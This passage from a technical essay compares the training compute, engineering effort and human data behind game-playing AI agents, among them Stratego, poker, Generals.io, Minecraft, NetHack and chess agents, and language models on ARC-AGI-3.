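The published figures roughly show how much of the saving came from cheaper operations and how much from using fewer of them. The prices for the two runs work out at about $2 an hour for each of DeepNash's TPU nodes and at most $2.60 an hour for an H100. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly ten times the speed of a TPU chip of DeepNash's generation. If each node was one chip, a dollar buys about seven times as many operations on the newer hardware, and the remaining factor of about 50 to 75 comes from using fewer operations.

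Counting passes through the networks gives a similar answer. Ataraxos played 208 billion steps and learned from about 50 billion of them. Playing a step takes one forward pass and learning from it takes the equivalent of three, so the total is 3.6 × 10¹¹ passes. If DeepNash used each example once, it would have needed 2–4 × 10¹³ passes, or 56 to 112 times as many. The networks differ in size, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

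The reduction in examples also has two sources. Ataraxos played 34 times fewer games and discarded at least three-quarters of the moves, which together give a factor of about 136, within the reported range of 100 to 200.

The simulator's contribution is harder to estimate because Sokota and colleagues didn't test a slower one. Theirs runs entirely on the GPU, and they aimed for about 10 million board updates a second. At that speed, one GPU could simulate every move of the training run in under six hours, so almost all of the week went to running and training the networks. A slower simulator could have made the run much more expensive.

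They also used the same approach for Barrage Stratego, a variant with 8 pieces per player instead of 40. Training took about 1,200 H100-hours, compared with 3,070 for the full game, and the agent beat three of the four top-ranked humans. Cutting the number of pieces by a factor of five reduced training compute by a factor of only 2.6. They didn't try to find the minimum compute needed for either game, so this comparison doesn't measure exactly how the compute needed grows with the number of pieces. But the difference is small compared with the reduction from DeepNash to Ataraxos.

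### Why six-player poker cost less

By the FLOP estimates given earlier, the six-player poker program Pluribus used about 8,000 times less training compute than the two-player program Libratus, which seems to contradict the idea that games with more players need more training compute. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built both programs.

Part of this gap arises because the figures cover different work. Brown and Sandholm reported about 25 million processor-core hours for Libratus, but 13 million of these went on experiments and evaluation. Calculating its main strategy before the match took about 6 million. The equivalent calculation for Pluribus took 12,400 core hours, or eight days on one 64-core server, and would have cost about $150 at cloud prices. Comparing only these calculations reduces the gap from a factor of 8,000 to about 480.

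Much of the remaining saving came from a better search method. Libratus had to search to the end of the hand, which took too much computation in the early betting rounds, so it needed a very detailed strategy for those rounds, calculated in advance. Pluribus could stop its search after a few moves, so it could start from a much rougher strategy.

Stopping early is difficult when information is hidden, because the value of a position depends on how both players would continue. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program looks one move ahead and assumes that its opponent will pick each option a third of the time. All three options seem equally good, so the program might always choose rock. A real opponent would notice and always choose paper.

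Pluribus avoids this mistake by letting every player choose among four ways of continuing after the search stops. One is the strategy calculated in advance, and the others are versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. A plan has to work against all four, so it can't depend on opponents playing one particular way. Pluribus also needed less hardware during play than Libratus, two processors compared with about 100, so it didn't reduce training by using more computation on each move.

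The target also changed. Brown and Sandholm built Libratus to approximate a strategy that no opponent could exploit, but they judged Pluribus by whether it beat strong humans in practice. The comparison therefore shows that a better method can more than offset the compute added by four extra players, not that extra players reduce the compute poker needs.

### How fast costs fell

The yearly rate is the total reduction raised to the power of one over the number of years. For example, a 100-fold reduction over two years is a tenfold reduction per year.

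In an early estimate for Go, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI calculated in 2020 that AlphaZero, a year after AlphaGo Zero, reached the same level with an eighth of the compute. Some of this saving may be because DeepMind kept training AlphaGo Zero after its progress had slowed. For image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed fell 44-fold over seven years, or only about 1.7-fold per year.

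| Comparison | Reduction | Years | Reduction per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero, compute | 8× | 1 | 8× |
| AlphaZero's method to KataGo, compute | 50× | 1.2–2.9 | 4–26× |
| DeepNash to Ataraxos, cost at 2025 prices | 375–560× | 3.4 | About 6× |
| DeepNash to Ataraxos, operations | 50–75× | 3.4 | 3–4× |
| Libratus to Pluribus, core hours for the main strategy | 480× | 2.5 | 12× |

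The range for KataGo depends on which dates are used. AlphaZero appeared in December 2017, and Wu published the first version of his paper in February 2019 and the last in November 2020. The poker figure compares two different games. The Stratego figures understate the saving because Ataraxos is also much stronger than DeepNash.

These rates are too unstable to extrapolate. A run that costs $1 million today would cost about $62,000 in two years if costs fell fourfold each year, but only $1,500 if they fell 26-fold. The reductions also came from a few new methods rather than steady progress. ELF OpenGo brought almost no reduction, while KataGo brought a 50-fold reduction soon afterwards.

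### What a second team already knows

The first team to master a game has to pick a method without knowing whether it will work, and may use far more computation than necessary to be on the safe side. A later team can copy what worked and look for computation to cut. Wu could build on earlier Go programs and on informal tests of how many positions to search. OpenAI had a similar advantage when it repeated its own Dota 2 result with a fifth of the compute.

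Ataraxos depended on knowledge that wasn't available to DeepNash's developers. Its learning and search methods come from 2023 and 2024 papers by Sokota and others, and the $8,000 doesn't include the cost of that research. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* describes how researchers had long assumed that algorithms based on game theory would clearly beat general-purpose learning methods in games with hidden information. A team that believed this in 2021 had little reason to try the cheaper approach.

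Like the landmark systems, these examples leave out most failed attempts, and nobody can calculate a rate of decline for a game that only one team has mastered. The resources typically needed have therefore probably fallen more slowly than the table suggests.

But some of the savings carry over to games a team is trying for the first time. No program had beaten top humans at Barrage Stratego before Ataraxos. Its developers also used the same approach to set a record in two-player Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with about a hundredth of the compute used by the previous best program. They trained the networks for each version of Hanabi in three days on a single GPU.

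The most useful precedent for a new game is therefore a recent, efficient agent for a similar game, even if the two games differ in size. In 2022, a developer using DeepNash to budget for superhuman Stratego would have started at several million dollars, and might have added more because DeepNash still lost to the best players. The run that achieved superhuman play three years later cost less than $8,000.

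## Engineering effort: people, simulators and hand-built aids

Training Ataraxos cost under $8,000, which covers the chips but not the people who wrote its code. Developers also have to build a simulator, choose training settings, and work out why runs fail. They decide whether to help the agent with extra rewards, human games or a pool of varied opponents. They seldom report how long this work took.

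### Timelines and author counts

Records of the large projects are better for dates than for staff time. OpenAI's one-against-one Dota 2 bot took five months, and the five-player version beat the world champions 20 months later. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster within nine months of its first matches against professionals. Estimating staff time from these durations would also require knowing how many people worked on each project.

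The number of authors on a paper is an unreliable measure of engineering effort because authors can spend very different amounts of time on a project. The DeepNash paper has 34 authors and the first Ataraxos paper has five, but Ataraxos could still have taken more work. If 34 people each gave a tenth of their time for six months, they would have worked about 20 person-months, while five people working full time over the same period would have worked 30.

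Author lists can also change or leave out contributors. The conference abstract of *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* is by Straka and Schmid, while the longer paper with the same title is by Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026). Straka's project page, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, thanks two more people, neither of them an author, who helped connect the agent to the game's servers.

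Generals.io is still a useful case because Straka led the work on two agents for the game and described both in detail. The first was his master's thesis project, and the second began playing on the public ladder about nine months after the first paper appeared.

### The first agent and its aids

Generals.io is a browser strategy game on a grid of up to 23×23 cells. Each player starts with one base, called a general, and wins by capturing the other player's. Holding more cells makes an army grow faster. Players can see only their own cells and the ones next to them. A turn lasts half a second, and a game can run to a thousand moves.

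For years the strongest program was Human.exe, which a hobbyist known as EklipZ wrote without machine learning. It chooses among about thirty hand-written plans and uses hand-written rules to guess where hidden armies are. Building it took programming and knowledge of the game, but no training compute.

*Artificial Generals Intelligence* (Straka and Schmid, 2025) describes the first learning agent to overtake it. Straka and Schmid had one H100 GPU and a simulator that produced about 3,500 steps a second. An agent that starts out moving at random almost never captures the enemy general on a full-size board, so they started with human games. They kept 16,320 of 347,000 recordings. In many of the others, both players sat idle, and a network that imitated those games learned to do nothing.

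The table shows how each later addition changed the agent. The win rates come from 2,000 games between each pair of versions, and the ladder positions are approximate.

| Version | Win rate against the previous version | Ladder position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of human games | | Top 150 |
| With self-play | 68.8% | Top 100 |
| With reward shaping as well | 71.9% | |
| With a pool of three opponents as well | 70.2% | Top 25 |

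Self-play alone made the agent attack constantly, and good defenders could beat it. Reward shaping encouraged it to build up land and armies first. The pool of the agent's own recent versions gave it more varied opponents. How much the pool helped against other players is less clear, because the agent beat the imitation version 73.6% of the time with or without the pool. Straka's project page attributes most of the climb to shaping.

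After 36 hours of training, the agent won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, but only about 10% of games against players in the ladder's top five.

### The second agent

The second agent started from random play and used no human games, reward shaping or opponent pool. The same network played both sides, and the only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The agent trained for seven days on four H200 GPUs.

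According to the October revision of the paper, the agent came first in ten consecutive weekly standings and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. An equally strong player would score 32–18 or better about 3% of the time, and 189–67 or better almost never. Both opponents knew they were playing a program. The agent sees what a human player sees, takes one action per turn and runs on a laptop without a GPU.

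Straka and colleagues also recalculated Elo ratings from all 173,776 ranked games played in the two months. The agent led the best human by 137 to 156 points, depending on how quickly the ratings respond to new results. The lead was statistically clear only at the slowest of the three response speeds they tried. The direct matches are stronger evidence of superhuman play than the standings.

### How much simulator speed the training used

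The new simulator runs thousands of games in parallel on a GPU. It reached 42.8 million steps a second on one H200, about 4,900 times the old simulator's peak on a 64-thread processor. The project page gives a higher speedup of 10,000 times, mostly because its baseline is the original set-up's 3,500 steps a second. When both simulators ran on the same processor, the new one was 78 times faster. Moving it to the GPU made it another 63 times faster.

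Training used very little of this speed. The project page lists the run as 260 billion steps, but the settings in the paper imply about 40 billion, because each of the four GPUs ran 512 games for 512 turns per training round, for about 38,000 rounds. Over seven days, that is 66,000 steps a second, or 16,500 per GPU. The simulator took at most about a tenth of a second of each 16-second round, and running and training the network took almost all of the rest. Even if the run had 260 billion steps, simulation would have taken less than 5% of the time.

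The old simulator would still have been a serious obstacle, because it would have needed more than 50 days to run 40 billion steps on the 64-thread processor. The new code could run them on the same processor in about a day. Most of the benefit was therefore available without a GPU simulator, although copying data between the processor and the GPUs would have slowed training.

*Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (Karten, Appapogu and Jin, 2026) reports similar gaps between simulator speed and training speed in other games. The table combines its measurements with the Generals.io figures, where training speeds are calculated from total steps and time. PufferLib is a library that connects fast game programs written in C to training code.

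| Game and simulator | Steps a second, simulator alone | Steps a second during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pong, PufferLib | 60 million | 850,000 |
| Pong, rewritten for GPU | 275 million | 35.5 million |
| Pokémon battles, original | 21,000 | 681 |
| Pokémon battles, rewritten for GPU | 500 million | 15.2 million |
| Generals.io, first agent | 3,500 | 1,100 |
| Generals.io, second agent (per GPU) | 42.8 million | 16,500 |

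The second Generals.io agent trained on about 15 times as many steps per GPU-hour as the first, not 4,900 times as many. The gain was smaller partly because the second agent's network was large, with 15.4 million parameters compared with about 2 million in the Pong and Pokémon tests.

Karten and colleagues report that simulation typically takes 50–90% of training time, so even an infinitely fast simulator would make training only two to ten times faster. The machines that ran the game accounted for about 30% of OpenAI Five's training bill, so a free simulator would have saved at most that share.

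A fast simulator matters most when the network is small or the plan needs a huge amount of practice. For example, Craftax is a rewrite of the game Crafter that runs 250 times faster, which helps explain how Zheng and colleagues could train an agent on 135 billion steps.

### Learning from fewer moves

Many Generals.io games are effectively decided long before they end, and the network learns little from the remaining moves. Like Ataraxos, the second agent therefore learned only from the quarter of its moves whose outcomes differed most from the value function's predictions. In tests on one GPU, this cut a training round from about 20 seconds to 9.

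Straka and colleagues tested agents that learned from all, 75%, 50% or 25% of the moves, with five 24-hour runs for each setting. Average Elo rose from 1,748 with all the moves to 1,898 with 75%, 1,956 with 50% and 1,991 with 25%. However, one of the five runs that kept 25% finished below every run that kept all the moves. The test is good evidence for discarding some moves, but it doesn't show that keeping a quarter is better than keeping half.

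The other change was parameter averaging. After each round, a separate copy of the network updates each parameter to a weighted average of 99.9% its old value and 0.1% the latest network's value. This smooths out abrupt changes between rounds. Near the end of the week, the averaged copy played about 30 Elo better than the latest network, and the averaging took almost no extra compute.

### Reward shaping against more practice

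The shaping in both projects gives each position a score, called its potential, and rewards the agent whenever that score rises. In the later test, the potential depends on how the two players' armies and land compare. Suppose the armies are equal and the agent goes from having as much land as its opponent to having 1.3 times as much. The potential rises from 0 to 0.3, so the agent immediately receives a reward of 0.3. When the game ends, the potential returns to zero and the agent loses that 0.3. A win is still worth 1 in total, so the best strategy is the same as without shaping, but the agent learns sooner which moves helped.

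The guarantee applies to the best possible strategy, not to what an agent has learned when training stops. In the first project, agents given different weights on land, armies and castles played visibly differently. One expanded aggressively, while another hoarded its army.

The two versions of the second paper differ on whether shaping helps when practice games are easy to generate. In June 2026, Straka and colleagues reported that runs with shaping became unstable late in training, while runs rewarded only for winning or losing did not. The October revision describes a new test with four runs of each kind on smaller boards. Shaping was slightly behind at first, but it led by 149 Elo after 24 hours on one GPU and by 93 after 48.

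After 48 hours, two of the four pairs were level, and the shaped runs in the other two led by 152 and 219 Elo. The average lead has a standard error of about 55 Elo, so the test can't show whether the benefit of shaping disappears with more training. The second agent's success shows that a developer can do without shaping given enough training. Shaping might have produced the same strength sooner, but nobody trained a shaped agent at full scale.

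### The aids that remained

The second agent still relies on some hand-built help. It receives 38 maps of the board as input, and 21 of them record something from earlier in the game, such as where it last saw an enemy army and which castles it has found. It also receives the opponent's total land and army for the last 512 turns. A network could learn its own way to remember such facts, but that would slow down training. The program blocks illegal moves, so the agent doesn't have to learn to avoid them.

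The second aid is a curriculum based on the starting distance between the two generals. At first they are 2 to 6 cells apart, so random moves often capture one. The distance increases in five stages to between 17 and 28 cells, and the agent moves up a stage when it wins at least 60% of 512 games against an opponent that moves at random. According to Straka and colleagues, training directly on full-size games did not work because an untrained agent won too rarely to learn. The curriculum takes the place of the human games used for the first agent.

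Both aids take much less work than Human.exe's plans, but they require someone to understand what makes the game hard. A developer might not find an equally simple curriculum for a game in which random play never wins from any starting position.

### What tuning cost

The October revision lists the compute used for each experiment in the paper.

| Experiment | Runs | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
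| Final agent | 1 | 672 |
| Schedules for the learning rate and for exploration | 3 | 2,016 |
| Share of moves kept for training | 20 | 480 |
| Reward shaping | 8 | 382 |
| Total | 32 | 3,550 |

The total is 5.3 times the final run, but it measures tuning only roughly. Some of these runs tested ideas for the paper after the agent was already playing on the ladder, and the table leaves out earlier trials of network shapes and other settings. At the $2.60 an hour assumed for Ataraxos's H100s, all the listed runs would have cost about $9,000, which is probably less than an engineer's pay for several months.

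More than half the listed compute went into testing schedules, which mattered little as long as the learning rate stayed within a suitable range. The developers had reason to test them because Sokota and colleagues had found their own schedules important in Stratego.

Short trials can also lead developers to choose the wrong settings. One setting, λ, controls how far the agent relies on actual results rather than its own value estimates. An agent with λ at 0.7 was ahead for the first 70 hours, but one with λ at 0.9 then overtook it and slowly extended its lead. A developer who compared the two for two days would have chosen the worse value for a week-long run. Training failed completely when Straka doubled another setting, the weight on errors in the value function, from its default.

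The developers saved work by using copied or default values for most settings, and they trained the final agent only once, without testing whether a smaller network would do as well. Straka's project page cites a study in which Rudolph and colleagues used more than 7,000 training runs to compare learning methods on games with hidden information, and found that specialised methods did no better than the general kind used in this project. Later teams can use that result without repeating the runs.

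### Coding agents as simulator builders

Karten and colleagues tested whether AI coding agents could write fast simulators, which they say has traditionally required months of specialised engineering. They gave an existing game program to Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google language model, and asked it for a faster equivalent. People wrote the prompts and designed the tests, and the model wrote all the simulator code.

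The model's usage fees ranged from $0.05 for Pong to about $6 for the Pokémon battle simulator, whose original version has over 100,000 lines of code. The Pokémon figure is an extrapolation from five of about 30 modules, and none of the figures include staff time. Training with the rewritten Pokémon simulator ran about 22,000 times faster because the original was a server for human players, but a rewritten Game Boy emulator made training only 1.5 times faster.

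Most of the difficulty was in checking the code. The agent first tested each component separately, then tested them in combination, and then compared complete games with the original. Finally, Karten and colleagues trained policies in each version and ran them in both. For a simulated running robot, an agent that could only compare complete runs had no working version after 42 attempts, but it needed only five attempts when it could also test components. Tests of single components found 68% of the bugs in the Pokémon simulator.

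A fast simulator isn't enough to produce an expert agent. Karten and colleagues trained a policy in their Pokémon simulator that won only 41% of its games against a simple hand-written bot, though they were testing whether the two simulators matched, not trying to reach expert play. *Compiled Agency* (2026) covers a broader role for coding agents, as game AI researchers, in games ranging from a roguelike to StarCraft II and Civilization.

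### Whether compute replaced engineering

The second Generals.io agent used about 19 times as many GPU-hours as the first and, going by the lower step count, about 280 times as much practice. The extra practice replaced the human games, shaping and opponent pool. But the developers also changed the network and the training method, partly by borrowing from Ataraxos, so the comparison doesn't show how much compute it takes to replace each aid.

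Some of the engineering moved into the simulator. Straka and colleagues wrote 145 tests and replayed 10,000 recorded games, comparing their simulator with the game's own engine after each of 3.9 million turns. They found no differences that affected a game. A simulator is easier to check than a hand-designed reward, because its output can be compared with the real game, while testing a reward takes long training runs whose results may disagree. A simulator is also easier to share. Other developers have built on the published simulator and agent, and some may have overtaken the agent, since it is second on the ladder at the time of writing, according to the project page.

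Generals.io has simple rules and a small board, so this approach took unusually little effort. Karten and colleagues warn that games may need additional engineering if they depend on network connections or have no fixed limit on the size of their state. A developer working on a large commercial game may also have no access to its code. Building the simulator could then take more staff time than the rest of the project, or the agent might have to learn from far less practice. The aids that Straka and colleagues dropped would then be worth reconsidering.

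## Human game records and pretrained models as a substitute for self-play

The first Generals.io agent and AlphaStar both learned from human games before they began self-play. Agents spend much of self-play discovering useful sequences of actions, and human records already contain many of these. General-purpose models may save even more, because their developers have usually already paid to train them for other purposes. The amount of practice an agent needs then depends less on the length of the game and more on how much of the game the records or the model already cover.

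### Two routes to a diamond in Minecraft

To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to chop wood, make tools of wood, stone and then iron, and dig deep underground. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at 20 a second. With a mouse and keyboard, even collecting one log from a nearby tree means holding the attack button for 60 steps in a row. An agent that presses the button at random half the time would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts, and its failed attempts would give it almost no indication of how close it had come.

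*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained an agent to play Minecraft using online video. The videos didn't record which keys the players pressed, so the team paid people to play for 1,962 hours while it recorded their key presses. It used these recordings to train a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it. That network labelled 70,000 hours of online video, and a second network learned to imitate the labelled play. The team then fine-tuned the second network on videos of the early game, and after that with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for obtaining each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

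DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), uses no human data. It has a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will get after each action. The policy practises on short sequences generated by this model, so the agent needs fewer steps in the real game. The agent also trains on each real step about 32 times.

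| | VPT | DreamerV3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human data | 70,000 hours of video, 1,962 hours with recorded keys | None |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard, including crafting menus | Simplified actions, with crafting as a single action |
| Steps in the real game | 16.8 billion | 100 million |
| Main hardware | 720 V100 GPUs for 9 days, then 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs for 6 days | One A100 GPU for 8.9 days |
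| Episodes with a diamond | Almost 20% (10 minutes each) | 0.4% (up to 30 minutes each) |

All ten DreamerV3 runs found at least one diamond during training, but only one episode in 250 produced a diamond by the end. The fine-tuned VPT agent found diamonds slightly more often than human players with the same ten-minute limit, who found them in 15% of episodes. It made a diamond pickaxe in only 2.5% of episodes, compared with 12% for the humans.

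Comparing the two projects doesn't show how much compute the human data saved, because DreamerV3's simplified controls made it much easier to break blocks. Baker and colleagues found that, with the full controls, a randomly initialized model trained by reinforcement learning never learned to collect logs reliably. Human data and easier controls each solved much of the exploration problem, so DreamerV3's nine GPU-days are a poor basis for a compute budget when a developer can use neither.

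A later agent, Dreamer 4, used the full controls and learned only from 2,541 hours of recorded play, without any practice in the real game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that the agent found diamonds in about seven of 1,000 one-hour episodes (0.7%). The paper also reports that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT's imitation agent, apparently counting all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI collected. The ratio is about 28 if we count only the 70,000 hours that OpenAI kept for training. Dreamer 4's two-billion-parameter models used 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU chips, far more hardware than DreamerV3 needed.

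### How much human play is enough

Small experiments can badly underestimate the value of human data. Baker and colleagues' imitation agents began to make crafting tables only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of video, so a developer who stopped at 1,000 hours might have concluded that imitation didn't work. The agents made stone tools only after training on the full 70,000 hours and fine-tuning on recordings of people building houses.

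The effect of network size was also misleading before fine-tuning. The smallest of three networks, with 71 million parameters, played best at first, but after fine-tuning on the house-building data the order reversed and the largest, with 500 million, came first. Baker and colleagues suggest that the larger networks had relied too heavily on the look of online videos, and adjusted quickly once they were trained on images from the game itself.

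The labels were cheap by comparison. Recording players' keypresses for about 100 hours, at a cost of roughly $2,000, would have been enough to produce labels almost as useful as the ones used. At the same rate, paying people to play for 70,000 hours would have cost $1.4 million. The saving depends on a large supply of free video, which a new or obscure game won't have.

All nine authors worked full time on VPT for more than six months, a total of at least 54 person-months, and four of them were involved for over a year.

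### Copying a program in NetHack

Imitation can also follow a scaling law. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues, 2023) trained agents to copy expert programs in eight Atari games and in NetHack, a long role-playing game with randomly generated dungeons. The NetHack expert, a bot with hand-written rules called AutoAscend, supplied up to 55 billion steps of play. The networks had 200,000 to 200 million parameters.

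In each game, the score rose smoothly with compute. Tuyls and colleagues used the trend to choose network sizes for larger NetHack runs, then trained those networks. One copied AutoAscend's actions with almost exactly the forecast accuracy, and two others scored slightly better than forecast. The extrapolations were modest. By the paper's own formula of six FLOP per parameter per step, the runs used 1.5 to 7 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit, while Zheng and colleagues forecast across a 100-fold increase.

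The best model size depended on whether the trend was used to predict how accurately the model copied actions or how high it scored. For 40 billion steps of data, the forecast was 138 million parameters for the best accuracy but only 32 million for the highest score.

The best agent scored 7,784, while AutoAscend averaged 17,274. Tuyls and colleagues expect the trend to level off well before the agent matches AutoAscend. One possible reason is that AutoAscend keeps track of things it saw long ago. Imitation became noticeably more accurate as the network's memory grew to 4,096 steps, so hidden information makes both imitation and self-play harder.

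An agent that matched AutoAscend would still be far from expert play, since human NetHack players average about 127,000 points. In Atari, the imitators' scores levelled off at the expert's average. More compute can therefore bring an imitator up to the level of the player it copies, but surpassing that level usually requires the agent to practise by playing the game itself. In NetHack, another team's agent that combined imitation with reinforcement learning scored 10,588.

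### Chess without search

Chess networks can learn from much better teachers, such as the chess program Stockfish. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish to estimate the value of every legal move in each position from 10 million online games. This produced 15.3 billion examples and took about 24 years of processor time, spread over many machines. Their networks learned to predict these values, then played the move with the highest predicted value without looking ahead.

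| Agent | Learned from | Elo in their tournament |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 million parameters, no search | Stockfish | 2,025 |
| 136 million parameters, no search | Stockfish | 2,259 |
| 270 million parameters, no search | Stockfish | 2,299 |
| AlphaZero's value network, no search | Self-play | 1,992 |
| AlphaZero with search | Self-play | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero's value network, no search | Self-play | 2,418 |
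| Leela Chess Zero with search | Self-play | 2,858 |
| Stockfish at the setting used for labelling | | 2,711 |

The largest network also reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs on the site was only 2,299. When its top five moves all looked almost certain to win, it played the move Stockfish chose, because it otherwise tended to switch between winning plans.

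Copying Stockfish didn't save much compute. Training used 41 billion examples of 79 tokens each (the symbols that describe a position and a move), which comes to about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP at six FLOP per parameter per token. That is around three-quarters of the estimate given earlier for AlphaZero's chess run, and the resulting agent is weaker than AlphaZero with search. Ruoss and colleagues were testing whether a network could replace search, not trying to train a strong player with little compute, so a smaller run might have done as well.

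Self-play can also produce networks that play well without search. According to Ruoss and colleagues, the design in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, outperforms theirs at a similar size and with less compute. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a recent Leela network, playing without search, won all five games against a player rated above 2100. An equally strong opponent would win all five about 3% of the time, so the match shows that the network is stronger than 2100, but not that it plays at grandmaster level.

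If no program plays a game well, developers can't generate labels like Stockfish's. They would have to either train the network to imitate human play or first train the expert program that the network is supposed to replace.

### General-purpose models at unfamiliar games

Language models learn mainly from text, and some can play games they have never practised. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of short puzzle games designed to test this. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games on a 64×64 grid of coloured cells, with at most seven kinds of action. The games come with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal from what happens on the screen. Each game has at least six levels, and people can solve all of the games.

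The score depends on how many actions a player needs the first time it plays a game. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), the score on a level depends on the square of the ratio between a human's action count and the agent's, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. Later levels count for more. *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that model unknown games by writing programs, lists 25 public games and 110 that the organisers keep back for testing.

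Ordinary reinforcement learning would score close to zero here. The designers checked that random play didn't get past the introductory levels in a million steps. If a human needs 100 actions on a level and an agent needs a million, the agent's score is one millionth of one percent.

In March 2026 the best general-purpose model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. An agent would get that score by solving every level with 26% more actions than the human, or by playing more efficiently and failing some levels. The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, the software ARC Prize uses to connect any model to the games. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. A forecast based only on training compute would therefore miss some of the remaining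 difficulty, which was in the engineering around the model.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from training on similar games. ARC Prize believes that training on similar tasks contributed to results on its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The hidden ARC-AGI-3 games are new, but a developer could generate thousands of puzzle games in the same style and train a model on them. The published result would then describe the model as general-purpose even though it had practised for the benchmark.

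### General-purpose models against specialists

Specialised chess programs are still far ahead of language models. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reported in April that no language model had reached competition level by reasoning in words. It named OpenAI's o3, which won a 2025 chess exhibition between language models on Kaggle, as the best reasoning model at chess, though newer models may have overtaken o3. Stockfish was rated 3,652 on a computer chess list at the time, and Leela 3,444.

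Specialised training can make a language model better at chess, but it takes much the same resources as training a chess network. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes a model trained on 3.1 billion chess positions. Stockfish analysed most of them for one second each, which adds up to about a century of processor time.

In longer games, results depend heavily on what the developer adds. A NetHack agent built on a pretrained language model scored 4,504, while Tuyls and colleagues' agent, trained from scratch on far more NetHack data, scored 7,784. In Minecraft, the language-model agent Voyager got about as far through the sequence of tools as DreamerV3, but it gave high-level commands to a scripting layer that people had written for the game, so it didn't have to learn low-level actions such as holding down a button.

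Dreamer 4's developers made a closer comparison by training several agents on the same Minecraft recordings. General pretraining helped, but it didn't replace learning about the game itself. An agent built on Gemma 3, Google's general model for text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes, which was better than an imitation agent trained from scratch. Dreamer 4 reached 29%, even though Gemma 3's pretraining had used much more data and compute. Part of Dreamer 4's lead came from its practice inside the world model.

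### Who pays for pretraining

Forecasters who include a pretrained model have to decide how much of its training to count toward the game's total. VPT is a useful example because Baker and colleagues reported the hardware used for each phase.

| Phase | Hardware | GPU-days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network that labels the videos | 32 A100s for 4 days | 128 |
| Imitation of 70,000 hours of video, largest network | 720 V100s for 9 days | 6,480 |
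| Imitation of early-game videos | 16 A100s for about 2 days | 32 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80 GPUs for 6 days, plus 56,719 CPUs | 480 |

The VPT agent that found diamonds came from a smaller training run than the 720-GPU one that Hafner and colleagues compare with DreamerV3's single GPU. To save compute, OpenAI used a network half the size and trained it for half as long, which should have taken about a quarter of the GPU time, or 1,600 GPU-days. On that estimate, the diamond agent took about 2,300 GPU-days in total, including about 500 specific to the diamond task.

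If ten Minecraft tasks split the compute for the general training phases equally, each would take about 690 GPU-days in total. With a hundred tasks, each would take about 530. How the shared compute is divided soon stops mattering here, because the task-specific training also takes a lot of compute.

For a language model, the choice can reverse the result. Ruoss and colleagues included GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that plays reasonable chess without chess-specific training. The table uses GPT-3's compute as a rough estimate for this model.

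| Agent | Result | Charging all training | Charging only training for the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, chess | 1,755 against bots | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | None |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, chess | 2,299 against bots | 5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 5 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| VPT, diamonds | Almost 20% of episodes | 2,300 GPU-days | 500 GPU-days |
| DreamerV3, diamonds | 0.4% of episodes | 9 GPU-days | 9 GPU-days |

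The language model played much worse than the specialised network, and its training used about 60 times as much compute in total. None of that training was specifically for chess, so the language model's compute is zero if only chess training is counted.

How much of the pretraining cost to count depends on the question. A developer who can already rent or download a model should leave it out, because that money is spent whether or not the model ever plays the game. Someone comparing how efficiently two methods learn should count all of it. Dividing the cost among tasks is reasonable for VPT, where the tasks are all in Minecraft, but there is no sensible way to count the tasks a language model can do. I would report one total with pretraining and one without, rather than try to estimate the game's fair share.

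Leaving out pretraining also makes the forecast depend on progress outside games. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 62.7% between March and September 2026. The games didn't get easier in that time, so their length and number of actions can't explain the increase.

Neither total includes the cost of running the game or the model. For VPT's reinforcement learning, the CPUs that ran Minecraft probably cost more than the GPUs. If each CPU was a single core, they would have cost about $99,000 at the price per core hour given earlier for Pluribus, compared with $30,000 for the GPUs at $2.60 an hour.

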